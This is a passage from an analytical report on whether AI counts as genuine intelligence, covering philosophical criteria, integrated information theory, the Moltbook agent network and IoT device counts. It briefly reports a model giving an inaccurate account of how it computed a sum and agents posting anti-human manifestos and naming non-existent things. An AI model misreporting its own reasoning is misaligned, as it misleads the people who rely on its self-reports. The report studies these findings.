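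So, unlike Block's lookup table, the model combines facts in steps, and its answer changes correctly when someone changes one of the facts. A teacher would accept that as a sign of understanding in a student. Searle could reply that the man in the room might follow the same steps, using a rulebook with an entry for Texas. Searle's conclusion covers all programs, so no discovery about what a program does could count against it.

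### Resemblance to the brain

Jeff Hawkins of Numenta reserves the phrase "machine intelligence" for systems that learn as he thinks the brain does. He makes his fullest case in *A Thousand Brains* (2021), where he proposes that the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, consists of about 150,000 similar columns. Each column learns its own models of objects by combining what it senses with where on the object it is sensing. When several fingers touch a cup, the columns for each finger make their own guesses, then settle on one answer by a kind of vote.

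Hawkins concludes from this theory that an intelligent system must learn continuously, learn by moving, use many models at once, and store knowledge in reference frames, which work like a map attached to each object. A language model learns in a separate training phase and mostly from text, so by his standard it is not truly intelligent.

The argument depends on a theory of the neocortex that neuroscientists have not established. Even if the theory is correct, the brain's method may not be the only one that works. Language models already prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games without cortical columns, so Hawkins's requirements are not necessary for those abilities.

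The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, has built the theory into a working program called Monty. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), by Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, tested it on simulated household objects. Monty moves a small sensor over an object, builds a model of its shape, and later identifies both the object and its orientation. It can also combine votes from several sensors to reach an answer sooner. Monty learned new objects quickly. It also compared well with standard deep-learning systems in remembering earlier objects, which those systems tend to forget as they learn new ones.

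Monty does far less than a mainstream model. It can't read a sentence, and recognizing objects is itself a narrow task. But on a small scale, it has the lasting learning that language models lack. Hawkins's view also implies that brain-like systems should learn more and forget less than other systems given equal experience, which others can test. If a larger version of Monty did so across many kinds of task, that would be good evidence for his method, but it wouldn't show that a system using another method lacks intelligence. His requirements concern how a system learns, and a system running on ordinary chips could meet them.

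### Goals of one's own

A system might solve any problem that people give it and yet want nothing. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, treats this as the dividing line between organisms and AI. His argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals, along with reasoning, learning and solving problems.
2. A system has goals of its own only if it makes and maintains itself.
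3. Algorithms do not make themselves. People supply their objectives, their data and the computers they run on.
4. No algorithm therefore has goals of its own, and none is generally intelligent.

The second step comes from biology. A cell makes its own proteins and membranes. The membranes keep the chemistry inside the cell stable, and that chemistry lets new proteins fold into working shapes. Because these processes depend on each other, the cell has to keep acting to exist, and nobody gave it that goal. Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. Jaeger accepts that a computer could simulate it, but he thinks the simulation would leave out something essential. Computers keep software separate from hardware, while in a cell the genes encode the enzymes that read them. He does not think a robot body would help, and he predicts that if anyone ever creates AGI, it will come from a biology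 laboratory.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar verdict on language models using more detailed criteria. They require that an agent be a product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. Language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third. The third has become easier to meet, since developers can now set models to run on a schedule and act without waiting for a message. Greater ability doesn't help with the first condition, because proving harder theorems doesn't make a model any more a product of its own activity.

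The first step in Jaeger's argument is the weakest. A mathematician is no less intelligent for working on a problem that an employer chose, and people also get many of their goals from evolution and upbringing. Jaeger could answer that evolution, unlike a programmer, has no purposes, so an organism's survival serves nobody else. Organisms and tools do differ in whose interests they serve, but that is a separate question from how well they think.

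Observers can also check some consequences of Jaeger's argument. He holds that algorithms operate in a "small world" where someone has defined everything in advance, so they cannot handle ill-defined problems or create new ways of representing knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 counts against this, since the model worked out the aim of each game for itself and devised its own shorthand for notes. Jaeger could still say that a game with fixed rules is a small world. Epoch AI's finding that models do worse on open-ended work than on well-defined tasks fits his view better.

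Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* offers an alternative in which agency comes in degrees along five dimensions: pursuing goals, acting without prompting, affecting the world directly, planning ahead, and acting for reasons that the system can reflect on. In the minimal sense, a system has a goal if attributing that goal helps to predict its behavior. A chess program qualifies, because an opponent can better predict its moves by assuming that it is trying to capture the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it does not seek out or maintain any particular state.

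Accounts that define agency as goal pursuit risk counting too many systems as agents. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat all keep returning to a stable state. They count a system as an agent only if it maintains itself and adjusts its behavior in anticipation of possible futures. They also give a provisional list of measurable signs that others can use to test whether a system, including an artificial one, qualifies.

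One experiment shows how well current agents support themselves. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents long-term memory, internet access and a budget that every action drew on, and observed them for about 12 weeks. An agent that ran out of money would stop. None earned enough to cover its costs, so the researchers began paying an allowance of $15 a day. The first income any agent earned was $5, from a stranger who bought a book of its essays.

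Masumori and colleagues conclude that models good at solving the problems they are given are much worse at finding the problems they must solve to keep themselves running. The agents failed partly for reasons unrelated to ability, because websites often demand a phone number or proof that the user is human. They also ran on models that are now months old. Their independence is hard to interpret because the researchers had changed the agents' standing instructions to encourage it. A newer agent that covered its own costs would show impressive initiative and score higher on Dung's dimensions. It would not satisfy Jaeger, because it would be paying for a computer rather than manufacturing its own parts.

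### Doing more with less

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that an intelligent system differs from a narrow one in its use of compression. It uses compact descriptions internally, much as an engineer can predict how water will flow from a few quantities, such as pressure and mass, without tracking every molecule. It also carries these descriptions from one field to another by analogy, as physicists do when they use the inverse square law for gravity, electric charge and sound. A gifted mathematician, they argue, does "more with less", while a vast collection of calculators does "more with more". A calculator does arithmetic better than any person but cannot adapt its methods to a new purpose.

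Krakauer and colleagues suspect that language models resemble a collection of separate tricks, which might be enough for a high score because the models have so many parameters and learn from so much text. They contrast this with how people learn from explanation. Monkeys and people can both learn by trial and error which arbitrary symbols belong together in which context, and both develop a similar pattern of brain activity. A person can develop the same pattern within minutes of hearing the rule in words. Krakauer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had demonstrated the equivalent in a language model.

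The philosopher Daniel Kilov replies in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that most human thinking would fail this standard too. He begins with a classic experiment on analogy. Participants first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by splitting his army and attacking along several roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions. In one version of the experiment, only 3 of 15 people found the solution without a hint. In another, everyone found it after the experimenters told them to use the story.

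Expertise is also narrower than it looks. Chess masters remember positions from real games very well, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When a new tax law replaced an old one, expert accountants had more trouble applying it than novices did. Kilov concludes that experts mostly rely on a huge stock of patterns, each useful in a small area. If that counts as intelligence in people, he argues, then an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialized modules with no unifying ideas, should count as AGI.

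Kilov grants that scientists sometimes carry an idea across fields, but suggests that those who do it repeatedly may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each flip a coin 20 times, he says, about ten will get 15 or more heads. The correct number is about 200, which makes his point stronger. A more serious problem is that his evidence shows that the skills people have acquired are narrow, but is less informative about their ability to acquire new ones. A radiologist who can't diagnose heart disease could learn to, whereas a collection of narrow systems might need someone to add that skill. Chollet's efficiency measure is meant to capture something closer to this ability to learn.

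Researchers can investigate this dispute by looking inside models, and so far they have found both compact ideas and collections of tricks. A network that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues see this as a possible case of compression, but note that another study described the network's model as a large "bag of heuristics". They also see only weak evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

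Lindsey and colleagues found similarly mixed evidence. When they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used much of the same internal machinery for all three languages. But when it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. A single model can therefore reuse shared machinery on one task and use separate pathways on another. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also far behind the leading models of December 2026, which may differ in how much they compress.

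A stronger test would be to measure how much machinery a model shares across very different tasks, then alter one shared part and see whether performance on all those tasks changes as the idea predicts. The suspicion of Krakauer and colleagues would have little support if models shared more machinery as they improved. If each new skill instead brought its own separate machinery, they would be right about how models work, but that would not settle their argument with Kilov over whether to call the result intelligence.

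### Testing for a mimic

Niazi (2026), in *Beyond mimicry*, tries to turn "genuine intelligence" into a set of measurements that would work on computers, brain-like chips and living neurons. It has four parts:

- **Complexity.** Testers disturb the system, for instance by randomly changing some of a language model's internal weights, and measure how hard its response is to compress. Doctors use a similar measure on people, whose brains respond to a magnetic pulse in a more complex way when they are conscious than in deep sleep.
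- **Global access.** Testers check whether information held in one part of the system suddenly becomes available to all the others. Global workspace theory says that this "ignition" happens in conscious perception.
- **Norms.** The system has a chance to gain a reward by breaking a rule it has accepted, and has to explain why it holds back.
- **Agency and repair.** Testers sabotage a long plan and see whether the system notices, looks for missing information and finds another way.

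According to the abstract, pilot studies demonstrate the method's feasibility, but the section on them gives procedures and expected outcomes, not measurements. Niazi also acknowledges that nobody has validated the battery on a large scale.

A good mimic could probably pass the two behavioral tests. Coding agents already routinely repair failed plans, and developers could train a model on temptations like those in the norms test. Niazi proposes unfamiliar dilemmas to prevent this, but concedes that the battery of tests may not distinguish a system that forms its own goals from one that has learned to maximize reward.

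The two internal tests are harder to fake, but other researchers have found problems with similar measures. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small artificial agents, some with a global workspace and some without. The agents with a workspace gave less complex responses to disturbances, though one might expect a more integrated system to give more complex ones. All their information had to pass through one narrow channel, which may have made their activity more uniform. An agent could therefore do worse on Niazi's complexity test because it had the structure that the global access test is meant to detect.

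In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) looked for ignition in small language models. Rahbar trained a simple classifier on each layer of a model to detect a piece of information, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, then measured how abruptly accuracy rose from one layer to the next. The average steepness was 130.0 in standard transformers, the design behind most language models, and 68.7 in models without the transformer's attention mechanism. The index fell from 113.1 to 11.8 when Rahbar shuffled the correct answers, so it does measure something real. But it did not rise steadily with model size, and the transformers included versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model that nobody considers generally intelligent. Sharp ignition is therefore a poor sign of true intelligence, though it may indicate something about a model's design.

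A test borrowed from brain research can also give wrong answers. Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, examined one that checks whether responses to a faint signal vary smoothly or fall into two distinct states, as global workspace theory predicts. For a language model, the signal is the number of clues in a text about an unnamed concept. Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 sets of responses that varied smoothly. The statistical models from the brain test, used unchanged, wrongly found two states in 989 of them. In the worst setting, they did so in 651 of 1,000 cases.

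The errors arose because some concepts need more clues than others. With a moderate number of clues, the easy concepts are already clear and the hard ones are not, so a method that assumes one threshold for all concepts wrongly reports two states. An adapted version made no such errors and correctly detected 599 of 600 two-state cases, although its margins of error were still too small in half of the smoothly varying settings. Such a test can therefore be repaired, but only by checking it on cases where the right answer is known.

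Doctors could check the complexity measure on people because people can say afterward whether they were conscious. No such cases exist for true intelligence, because nobody has a machine that everyone agrees is truly intelligent, or an accepted way to prove that one is a mimic. Developers could at least build a deliberate mimic, such as a small version of Block's lookup machine, and see whether it fails the measures. Niazi calls for a comparison along these lines. Even if the mimic failed and people passed, a language model's score would be hard to interpret, because the model is unlike both. Two of the measures also come from research on consciousness, which is different from intelligence, since a mouse is probably conscious but can't prove a theorem.

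### Where evidence can decide

One way to judge a criterion is to ask what result would change its supporters' minds. Krakauer and colleagues say what kind of internal structure would persuade them. Hawkins's criterion is partly testable, since his method might or might not produce better learners. For Jaeger's criterion, people already agree on the main fact, that no current AI manufactures itself. They still have to decide whether general intelligence requires self-manufacture, which is a choice about how to use the term. Searle's criterion is the hardest to test, because no behavior and no discovery about a program could satisfy it.

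The choice of criterion also affects whether merging technologies could produce a machine intelligence. Searle's reasoning implies that a billion sensors would only give a program more symbols to process. Under Jaeger's criterion, a network that people build, repair and power does not make itself, however many devices it includes. Someone who calls today's AI narrow for either reason can't consistently expect connecting it to more things to produce a true machine intelligence. Hawkins's criterion fits the merging claim better, because it requires a system to sense and move. For Krakauer and colleagues, a lot of new data would help only if the system found simpler ideas in it.

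## Whether connection alone makes a network intelligent

In the simplest version of the merging claim, engineers keep linking computers and devices for ordinary reasons until the network is large enough to "wake up", without anyone having to design a mind. Waking up could mean becoming conscious, so that there is something it is like to be the network, or becoming intelligent, so that the network can solve problems its parts could not. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and most of the theory about networks waking up concerns consciousness.

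### Whether the users count

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Single computers might wake up, biologists might improve the human brain, or people might become so closely joined to computers that they counted as superhuman. The fourth possibility is that large computer networks "(and their associated users)" wake up, a wording that makes people part of the new mind.

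In the rest of the essay, Vinge treats networks as a form of intelligence amplification, his term for technology that extends human abilities, and contrasts it with AI. His example is Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He thought the computer systems of the time would have collapsed under their own complexity if their administrators couldn't have asked Usenet's "group mind" for help. In the only sentence that leaves people out, he wrote that if networking spread into the small computers embedded in other machines, it might seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened. That is close to the idea of an intelligent Internet of Things, but Vinge doesn't explain how it would happen.

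The "global brain" is a similar idea. Peter Russell coined the term in 1982, and Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, later tried to make the idea scientific. He too counts the users as part of the system, which consists of the planet's communication network and all the people and machines it links. He compares web pages to neurons and hyperlinks to synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. Heylighen expects the parts to become so well coordinated that they form a whole more intelligent than any person.

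If users count as part of the network, a modest version of this mind already exists. Volunteers have written an online encyclopedia that contains far more than any of them knows, and programmers who have never met maintain software that none of them could have written alone. The network makes these collective abilities possible, but most of the intelligence comes from the people, so these are not examples of a machine intelligence distinct from today's AI. That would require the network to become intelligent without relying on its users' intelligence, and neither Vinge nor Heylighen shows how it could.

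### Counting transistors and neurons

In a 2013 interview with WIRED, the neuroscientist Christof Koch compared the internet with a brain. He estimated that the internet linked about 10 billion computers, each with a couple of billion transistors in its processor:

10¹⁰ computers × 2 × 10⁹ transistors = 2 × 10¹⁹ transistors

Koch estimated that the internet had at least 10¹⁹ transistors. That is roughly 10,000 times the number of synapses in a human brain, which has about 10¹⁵.

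Koch said that whether the internet was more complex than a brain depended on how integrated it was. He noted that neurons stay connected all the time, while computers on the internet send data in packets and switch rapidly from one partner to another. He nevertheless believed that it feels like something to be the internet. Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness* later called the idea of a conscious internet "distinctly speculative". Koch was talking about experience, not about whether the internet could solve a problem.

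The comparison also depends on treating a transistor and a synapse as equivalent. A transistor is a switch, while a synapse has a strength that experience can adjust, and these strengths store much of what a brain has learned. The fast memory on a chip typically uses six transistors per bit, so holding one adjustable 16-bit number takes about 100. If each synapse counts as one such number, the internet's lead shrinks from 10,000 times to about 100 times, even with every transistor used for memory and none for calculation. Other reasonable assumptions would give different ratios.

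Even an accurate count would be of little use, because the number of neurons in a part of the brain is a poor guide to its role in consciousness. Tononi and Koch (2015) point out in *Consciousness* that 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. People who lose most of their cerebellum walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but they don't report being any less conscious. Four-fifths of the brain's neurons therefore seem to contribute little or nothing to consciousness.

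The number of neurons is no better a guide to intelligence. A bee has about 800,000 neurons, according to Tononi and Koch, yet Koch told WIRED that honeybees can recognize individual faces, tell one another where food is and find their way through complex mazes. The cerebellum has more than 80,000 times as many neurons, but nobody expects it to do any of this by itself.

### What would do the learning

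A brain becomes capable because its connections change in response to results. When a child reaches for a cup and misses, the brain adjusts, and the next attempt is a little better. A language model in training also improves by having its errors corrected. This kind of learning needs a task, a measure of success, and a way for the result to change the connections that produced it.

The number of parts and links in a network is not enough to make it intelligent. The chips that trained GPT-4 had the same transistors and cables on the last day of training as on the first. Training changed only the model's adjustable numbers, yet the model went from producing gibberish to holding conversations and writing programs.

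Some parts of the internet do adjust to results. For example, routers, the devices that forward packets, find a new path when a cable fails. But router software is extremely narrow, because it responds only to whether data arrives. A network could deliver every packet without understanding the contents, just as a postal service can deliver letters without reading them.

Heylighen saw the need for learning, and in 1996 he and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms that would let the web reorganize itself by strengthening links that people often followed. Search engines and video sites now do something similar on a huge scale, using people's clicks to learn what to show next. But engineers at a particular company design each of these systems, choose its measure of success and train it in the company's data centers. If one of them became generally intelligent, its training would be the cause, and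 the network would be a source of data.

Users also learn from results when they correct an article or repair a faulty program, but most of that learning happens in their brains. No process rewards the internet as a whole for thinking well. Companies lay new cables, for example, because customers will pay for the traffic.

Connections could matter if a process did reward the performance of the whole system. Tononi and Koch describe simulations in which simple artificial creatures had to get through mazes. The creatures that did best left the most offspring, and over 60,000 generations the creatures' small networks became more integrated as they adapted to the mazes. Tononi and Koch suggest that integrated networks can fit more functions into a limited number of parts. But integration grew in these simulations because selection kept the networks that worked.

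### How to measure integration

Koch's phrase "degree of integration", which he applied to the internet, refers to integrated information theory. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed the theory to explain which physical systems are conscious and how conscious they are. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much of a system's causal structure is lost when the system is cut into parts. According to the theory, a system with a Φ of zero is not conscious, and a higher Φ means more consciousness.

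To calculate Φ, a researcher divides the system in two, replaces the signals crossing the divide with random noise, one direction at a time, and measures how much less the parts determine about one another's past and future states. The division that causes the smallest loss sets the value of Φ, because a system that can be split with little loss is poorly integrated.

Three tiny networks show how this works. Each has two nodes, A and B, which can be on or off.

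- **Each node copies the other.** If A is on and B is off, then a moment later A is off and B is on. Each node fully determines what the other does next, so noise in either direction destroys one bit of information.
- **Each node copies only itself.** A stays as it is and so does B. Separating them changes nothing. They form a system only in the eyes of someone who draws a box around them.
- **A one-way chain.** An outside signal sets A, and B copies A. Noise on the link from A to B destroys one bit, but B has no effect on A, so a cut in the other direction costs nothing.

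| Network | Lost by cutting A→B | Lost by cutting B→A | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copies the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Each copies itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-way chain | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

This is a simplified calculation. Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014) set out the full one in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*. It compares everything that each combination of parts determines about the rest, and it leads to the same conclusions. On their theory, a light detector made of two elements that affect each other has a Φ of 1 and is very slightly conscious, while a one-way version isn't conscious at all. They compare the one-way version to an employee who writes up recordings of board meetings. The board affects the employee, but if he can't affect the board, he isn't part of it.

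Their larger examples show that adding connections can even reduce integration. In one network of five elements, every element is linked to itself and all the others, but Φ is low because the elements all do the same thing and combining them adds nothing. Another network has only three incoming and three outgoing links per element, arranged differently for each, and its Φ is high. A third consists of three pairs linked to one another. It doesn't count as a single conscious system, because each pair is more integrated than the whole. Oizumi and colleagues think the cerebellum may be like this, since it consists of small modules that work largely independently.

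### What the theory implies for the internet

The example of the three pairs depends on a rule called exclusion, which says that when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi and Koch illustrate it with five small groups of elements that each have a Φ of 0.19. The groups interact, but the network they form together has a Φ of only 0.03, so there are five tiny consciousnesses and no larger one. Two people in conversation likewise affect each other far less than the neurons inside each person's head affect one another. Tononi and Koch conclude that neither the pair nor the more than 300 million people in the United States form a joint mind.

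The exclusion rule counts against a conscious internet that includes its users, because their brains are much more tightly integrated than the network and so remain separate minds. If the network ever became more integrated than the brains, the users would lose their individual consciousness to it. Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, reports a related objection from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Under the theory, a person could lose consciousness at once if a tiny organism became part of their brain, because the brain and the organism together would take priority over the brain alone.

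Counting only the computers, and not their users, doesn't much strengthen the case that the internet is conscious. Tononi and Koch suspect that an ordinary computer is a collection of tiny conscious systems with very low Φ, rather than one large one, because each part of a digital circuit has direct links to only a few others. They apply this even to a computer that simulates a human brain in full detail. They argue that simulating a brain does not make a computer conscious, just as simulating a giant star does not bend space around the computer. If a single computer is not one conscious system, it is hard to see why billions of them, exchanging packets over much weaker links, would form one. The 2015 paper therefore gives good reason to doubt Koch's remark two years earlier that it feels like something to be the internet.

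Researchers can calculate integrated information (Φ) exactly only for very small networks, because the calculation requires comparing the possible ways to divide a system into two parts. The number of divisions roughly doubles with each added element, so a network of only 300 elements has more than 10⁹⁰. For the internet or a brain, researchers have to reason from the general pattern of connections.

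### Integration without intelligence

Even a reliable measurement of Φ would not show whether the internet was intelligent, because the theory allows a system to have either without the other. Oizumi and colleagues show that a one-way network with many more elements can give the same outputs as a network with feedback for a limited number of steps, even though the one-way network has a Φ of zero. Tononi and Koch accept that a machine could therefore pass Turing's test, and behave just like a person, without having any experience.

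Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* describes the opposite case, a system with enormous Φ and no intelligence. The system takes a long list of numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at many points. With only two numbers, *a* and *b*, the outputs might be *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*, so changing either input changes both outputs. In a large version, every output also depends on every input, so any way of dividing the system in two destroys a lot of information.

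Aaronson calculated that a version of this system has a Φ equal to half the information it contains. With about 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thought existing computers could handle, its Φ would exceed any plausible value for the human brain. Yet it does only simple arithmetic, of the kind used to correct errors on CDs and DVDs. He concluded that a high Φ might be necessary for consciousness but can't be sufficient.

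Aaronson also considered two objections to this conclusion. First, real circuits don't connect everything to everything, so a physical version might have a much lower Φ. He replied that engineers can achieve similar integration with as few as three wires per logic gate. Second, his system runs only in one direction, like the chain with a Φ of zero. He replied that someone could repeatedly feed the output back in as the next input.

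Tononi responded with a 14-page defense, which Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* describes and answers. Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further, holding that even a flat grid of XOR gates would be conscious if it were large enough. An XOR gate is a simple component that switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The Φ of such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates, so a grid of a million gates would score about 1,000. The Φ of a single line of the same gates would stay very low however long the line became.

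Tononi argued that common sense is a bad judge of such cases, since it once led people to believe that the Sun went around the Earth. He thought scientists should test the theory against established findings, such as that people remain conscious without a cerebellum. Aaronson replied that nobody has an independent instrument for detecting consciousness, so a theory has to start from clear cases. If a new thermometer showed that boiling water was colder than ice, he argued, people should replace the thermometer. He also found Tononi's use of the cerebellum inconsistent. The cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that it cannot report. Tononi dismissed that possibility as implausible, but he did not let Aaronson dismiss the conscious grid for the same reason.

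Cerullo weakened the evidence from the cerebellum in another way, by inventing a deliberately trivial theory in which consciousness is information traveling in loops. This theory also implies that the cerebellum is not conscious, because its modules have few links through which information could circulate. So the cerebellum isn't evidence for Φ over much simpler theories. Aaronson and Cerullo are more convincing here, although integration may still be one of several things consciousness requires.

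Neither Tononi nor Aaronson gives any reason to expect that integration alone would enable a network to solve problems. Tononi thinks a huge grid of gates would have experiences and Aaronson thinks it wouldn't, but either way the grid can't plan a meal or learn a game.

### A social network for AI agents

Until 2026, supporters of the idea that connection alone makes a network intelligent could say that nobody had tested it with suitable parts, because routers and thermostats have no general intelligence to combine. Moltbook, a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, came much closer to a fair test. Agents there post, comment, vote posts up or down and join communities on particular topics.

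The agents run on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act without a person typing each request. The owner writes a file describing the agent's personality, and every few hours the software wakes the agent to read what others have posted and decide whether to respond. Unlike agents that divide up a job as a team, these agents get no common task from the platform.

In the first results, agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos against humanity and appeared to invent a private language. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity".

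Moltbook was much smaller than its headline figures suggested. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) uses data collected from Moltbook's creation until October 6 and cites an investigation by the security firm Wiz into who controlled the accounts.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents | more than 1.5 million |
| Agents that posted or commented at least once | 184,909 |
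| Agents active in the busiest week | about 124,000 |
| People controlling the registered agents | about 17,000 |
| Posts | about 4.2 million |
| Comments | about 19.6 million |

Only about 12% of the registered agents ever wrote anything. Each owner had 88 agents on average, and nothing on the site stopped anyone from registering large numbers with a script. The number of agents active each week quickly fell to less than a tenth of its peak, although agents were still producing about 10,000 posts a day in October.

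### Human-like patterns

De Marzo and colleagues found that the agents' collective behavior resembled that of people online. Most posts received little attention, while a few received a great deal. A few communities attracted most of the activity. Interest in a post faded roughly in inverse proportion to its age, as other researchers had found on Twitter.

Moltbook also differed from Reddit in some ways. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments gets about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook it got only about six times as many, and the gap remained when De Marzo and colleagues checked for explanations such as downvotes or the author's popularity. Conversations were also shallow: in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically three levels deep and rarely exceeded seven. As discussions grew, more agents answered the original post, but the reply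 chains got hardly any longer.

The similarities are weak evidence of a group mind. Many systems that do not think produce very uneven distributions, such as the sizes of earthquakes. On a site that ranks posts by votes, they could arise simply because popular posts are easier to find and so become more popular. The agents' models had also learned from a great deal of human writing, including online discussions. De Marzo and colleagues claim only that groups of agents and groups of people share some structural patterns.

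### Whether the agents influenced one another

A group can think together only if what one member contributes changes what others do. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such changes in Moltbook's first weeks. They used software to represent each post's meaning as a list of numbers, so they could measure how similar any two posts were.

The researchers first examined whether agents learned from votes. For each agent, they took a run of posts, for example ten, and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. If the agent was responding to approval, its next posts should have moved toward the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. On average, the next posts did neither, and the results looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.

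Li and colleagues next examined whether agents learned from conversation by comparing an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Agents could respond sensibly to what they read, but their later posts were no more similar to the post they had commented on than one would expect by chance. The researchers call this interaction without influence.

The network didn't develop lasting leaders either. A few agents were highly influential on any given day, but which ones changed from day to day. When the researchers posted questions asking which users or posts mattered most, the agents did not agree on an answer, and some named things that did not exist. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had no shared memory, and that size and frequent interaction are not enough to make agents adapt to one another.

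Part of the explanation is probably that language models don't learn lastingly from experience, so an agent could carry a lesson forward only in its notes. Moltbook, like the internet in general, gained many connections but had no process for improving them based on results.

The study covers only Moltbook's first weeks, and it measures the topics and style of posts. An agent might learn a useful fact from another and apply it elsewhere without changing what it writes about on Moltbook, which these measurements would not detect.

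### How much people were steering

People, rather than the agents, may have produced the most impressive behavior. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the agents' regular waking cycle to estimate which ones were acting by themselves. An agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can tell it to post at any moment. For each agent with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, and one with gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours scores above 1.

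Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classified as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which he took as a sign of human influence, and the rest fell between. He then traced six of the phenomena that had made Moltbook famous. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, the platform's design had encouraged a fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed.

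Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Li cites an investigation by the technology news site 404 Media, which found that a security flaw had let people post as any agent. Some of the most widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. Li also found that four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in his data, with timing coordinated to within a second. Their share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened.

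Irregular timing is still only indirect evidence of human influence. An agent might skip a cycle because it has nothing to post. If it had a one-in-four chance of posting each cycle, it would score about 0.87, which is in the uncertain range but below Li's threshold for human influence. Technical failures or bursts of activity on the site could push an autonomous agent above 1. Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, showed no significant association with timing. He takes this to mean that they capture different kinds of influence, but it also means they don't confirm his classification.

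He looked for confirmation in a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. About 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterward had irregular timing, well above the share in the full dataset. This fits his interpretation, since people who steer their agents would notice the shutdown sooner. The result shows that these owners were attentive, but not that they dictated particular posts. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the security flaw and the traced screenshots alone make the famous episodes poor evidence of spontaneous machine intelligence.

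### Whether the network could do more than its members

These studies measured activity, influence and human steering, not ability. A direct test would give the same hard problems to the network and to a single agent running the network's best model, with equal total computation for each. If the network solved problems that the single agent could not, it would have an ability that its members lacked. Producing four million posts does not show such an ability, because each agent can already write posts.

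The available evidence suggests that Moltbook would do badly on such a test. A network can solve a problem too hard for any one member only if its agents build on each other's partial results and the network keeps what they find. Li and colleagues detected almost no lasting influence and no shared memory, and reply chains about three levels deep leave little room for a long argument. A single language model can write even the most striking products, the religion and the manifestos, on request.

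Moltbook was full of spam, people interfered with it, and many of its agents ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed, so it doesn't prove that no network could become intelligent. But intelligence was much more likely to emerge from connection there than among Vinge's embedded computers, because every active member could already read, write and reason. Anyone who still expects connection to produce intelligence has to explain why it would appear among sensors and appliances when tens of thousands of language models in conversation showed no clear sign of it.

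## What sensors and robots add

The agents on Moltbook had little to learn from except one another's text. Sensors and robots would give a model data from the physical world. People who favor this route usually believe that general intelligence needs contact with that world, and that billions of connected devices can now provide it. It is easier to check how much the devices could provide than whether general intelligence needs it.

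### Twenty-one billion things

IoT Analytics, a market research firm, puts the number of connected devices at 21.1 billion at the end of 2025, 45% of them in businesses. Transforma Insights' *Global IoT connections will grow from 21 billion in 2025* (2026) gives nearly the same total, with consumer devices making up almost 60%. The firms differ more on the share of devices that connect through mobile phone networks. Transforma Insights estimates 11.3%, while IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025), which carries IoT Analytics' figures, gives 22%.

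Most connected devices are simple. Transforma Insights expects the largest groups in 2035 to be electronic shelf labels, which show prices in shops, and audio and video equipment such as TVs and smart speakers. Portable electronics, building controls and lighting come next in its forecast, with over 3 billion devices each. Smart electricity meters are also common, and IoT Analytics reports that Canada, China and France have reached 100% adoption. The firm estimates that less than 1% of connected devices contain a dedicated AI chip.

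A shelf label mainly receives data, because it displays prices sent by the shop. A meter periodically reports electricity use, and a connected lamp can report whether it is on. A learning system gains little from such reports because it can predict nearly all of them.

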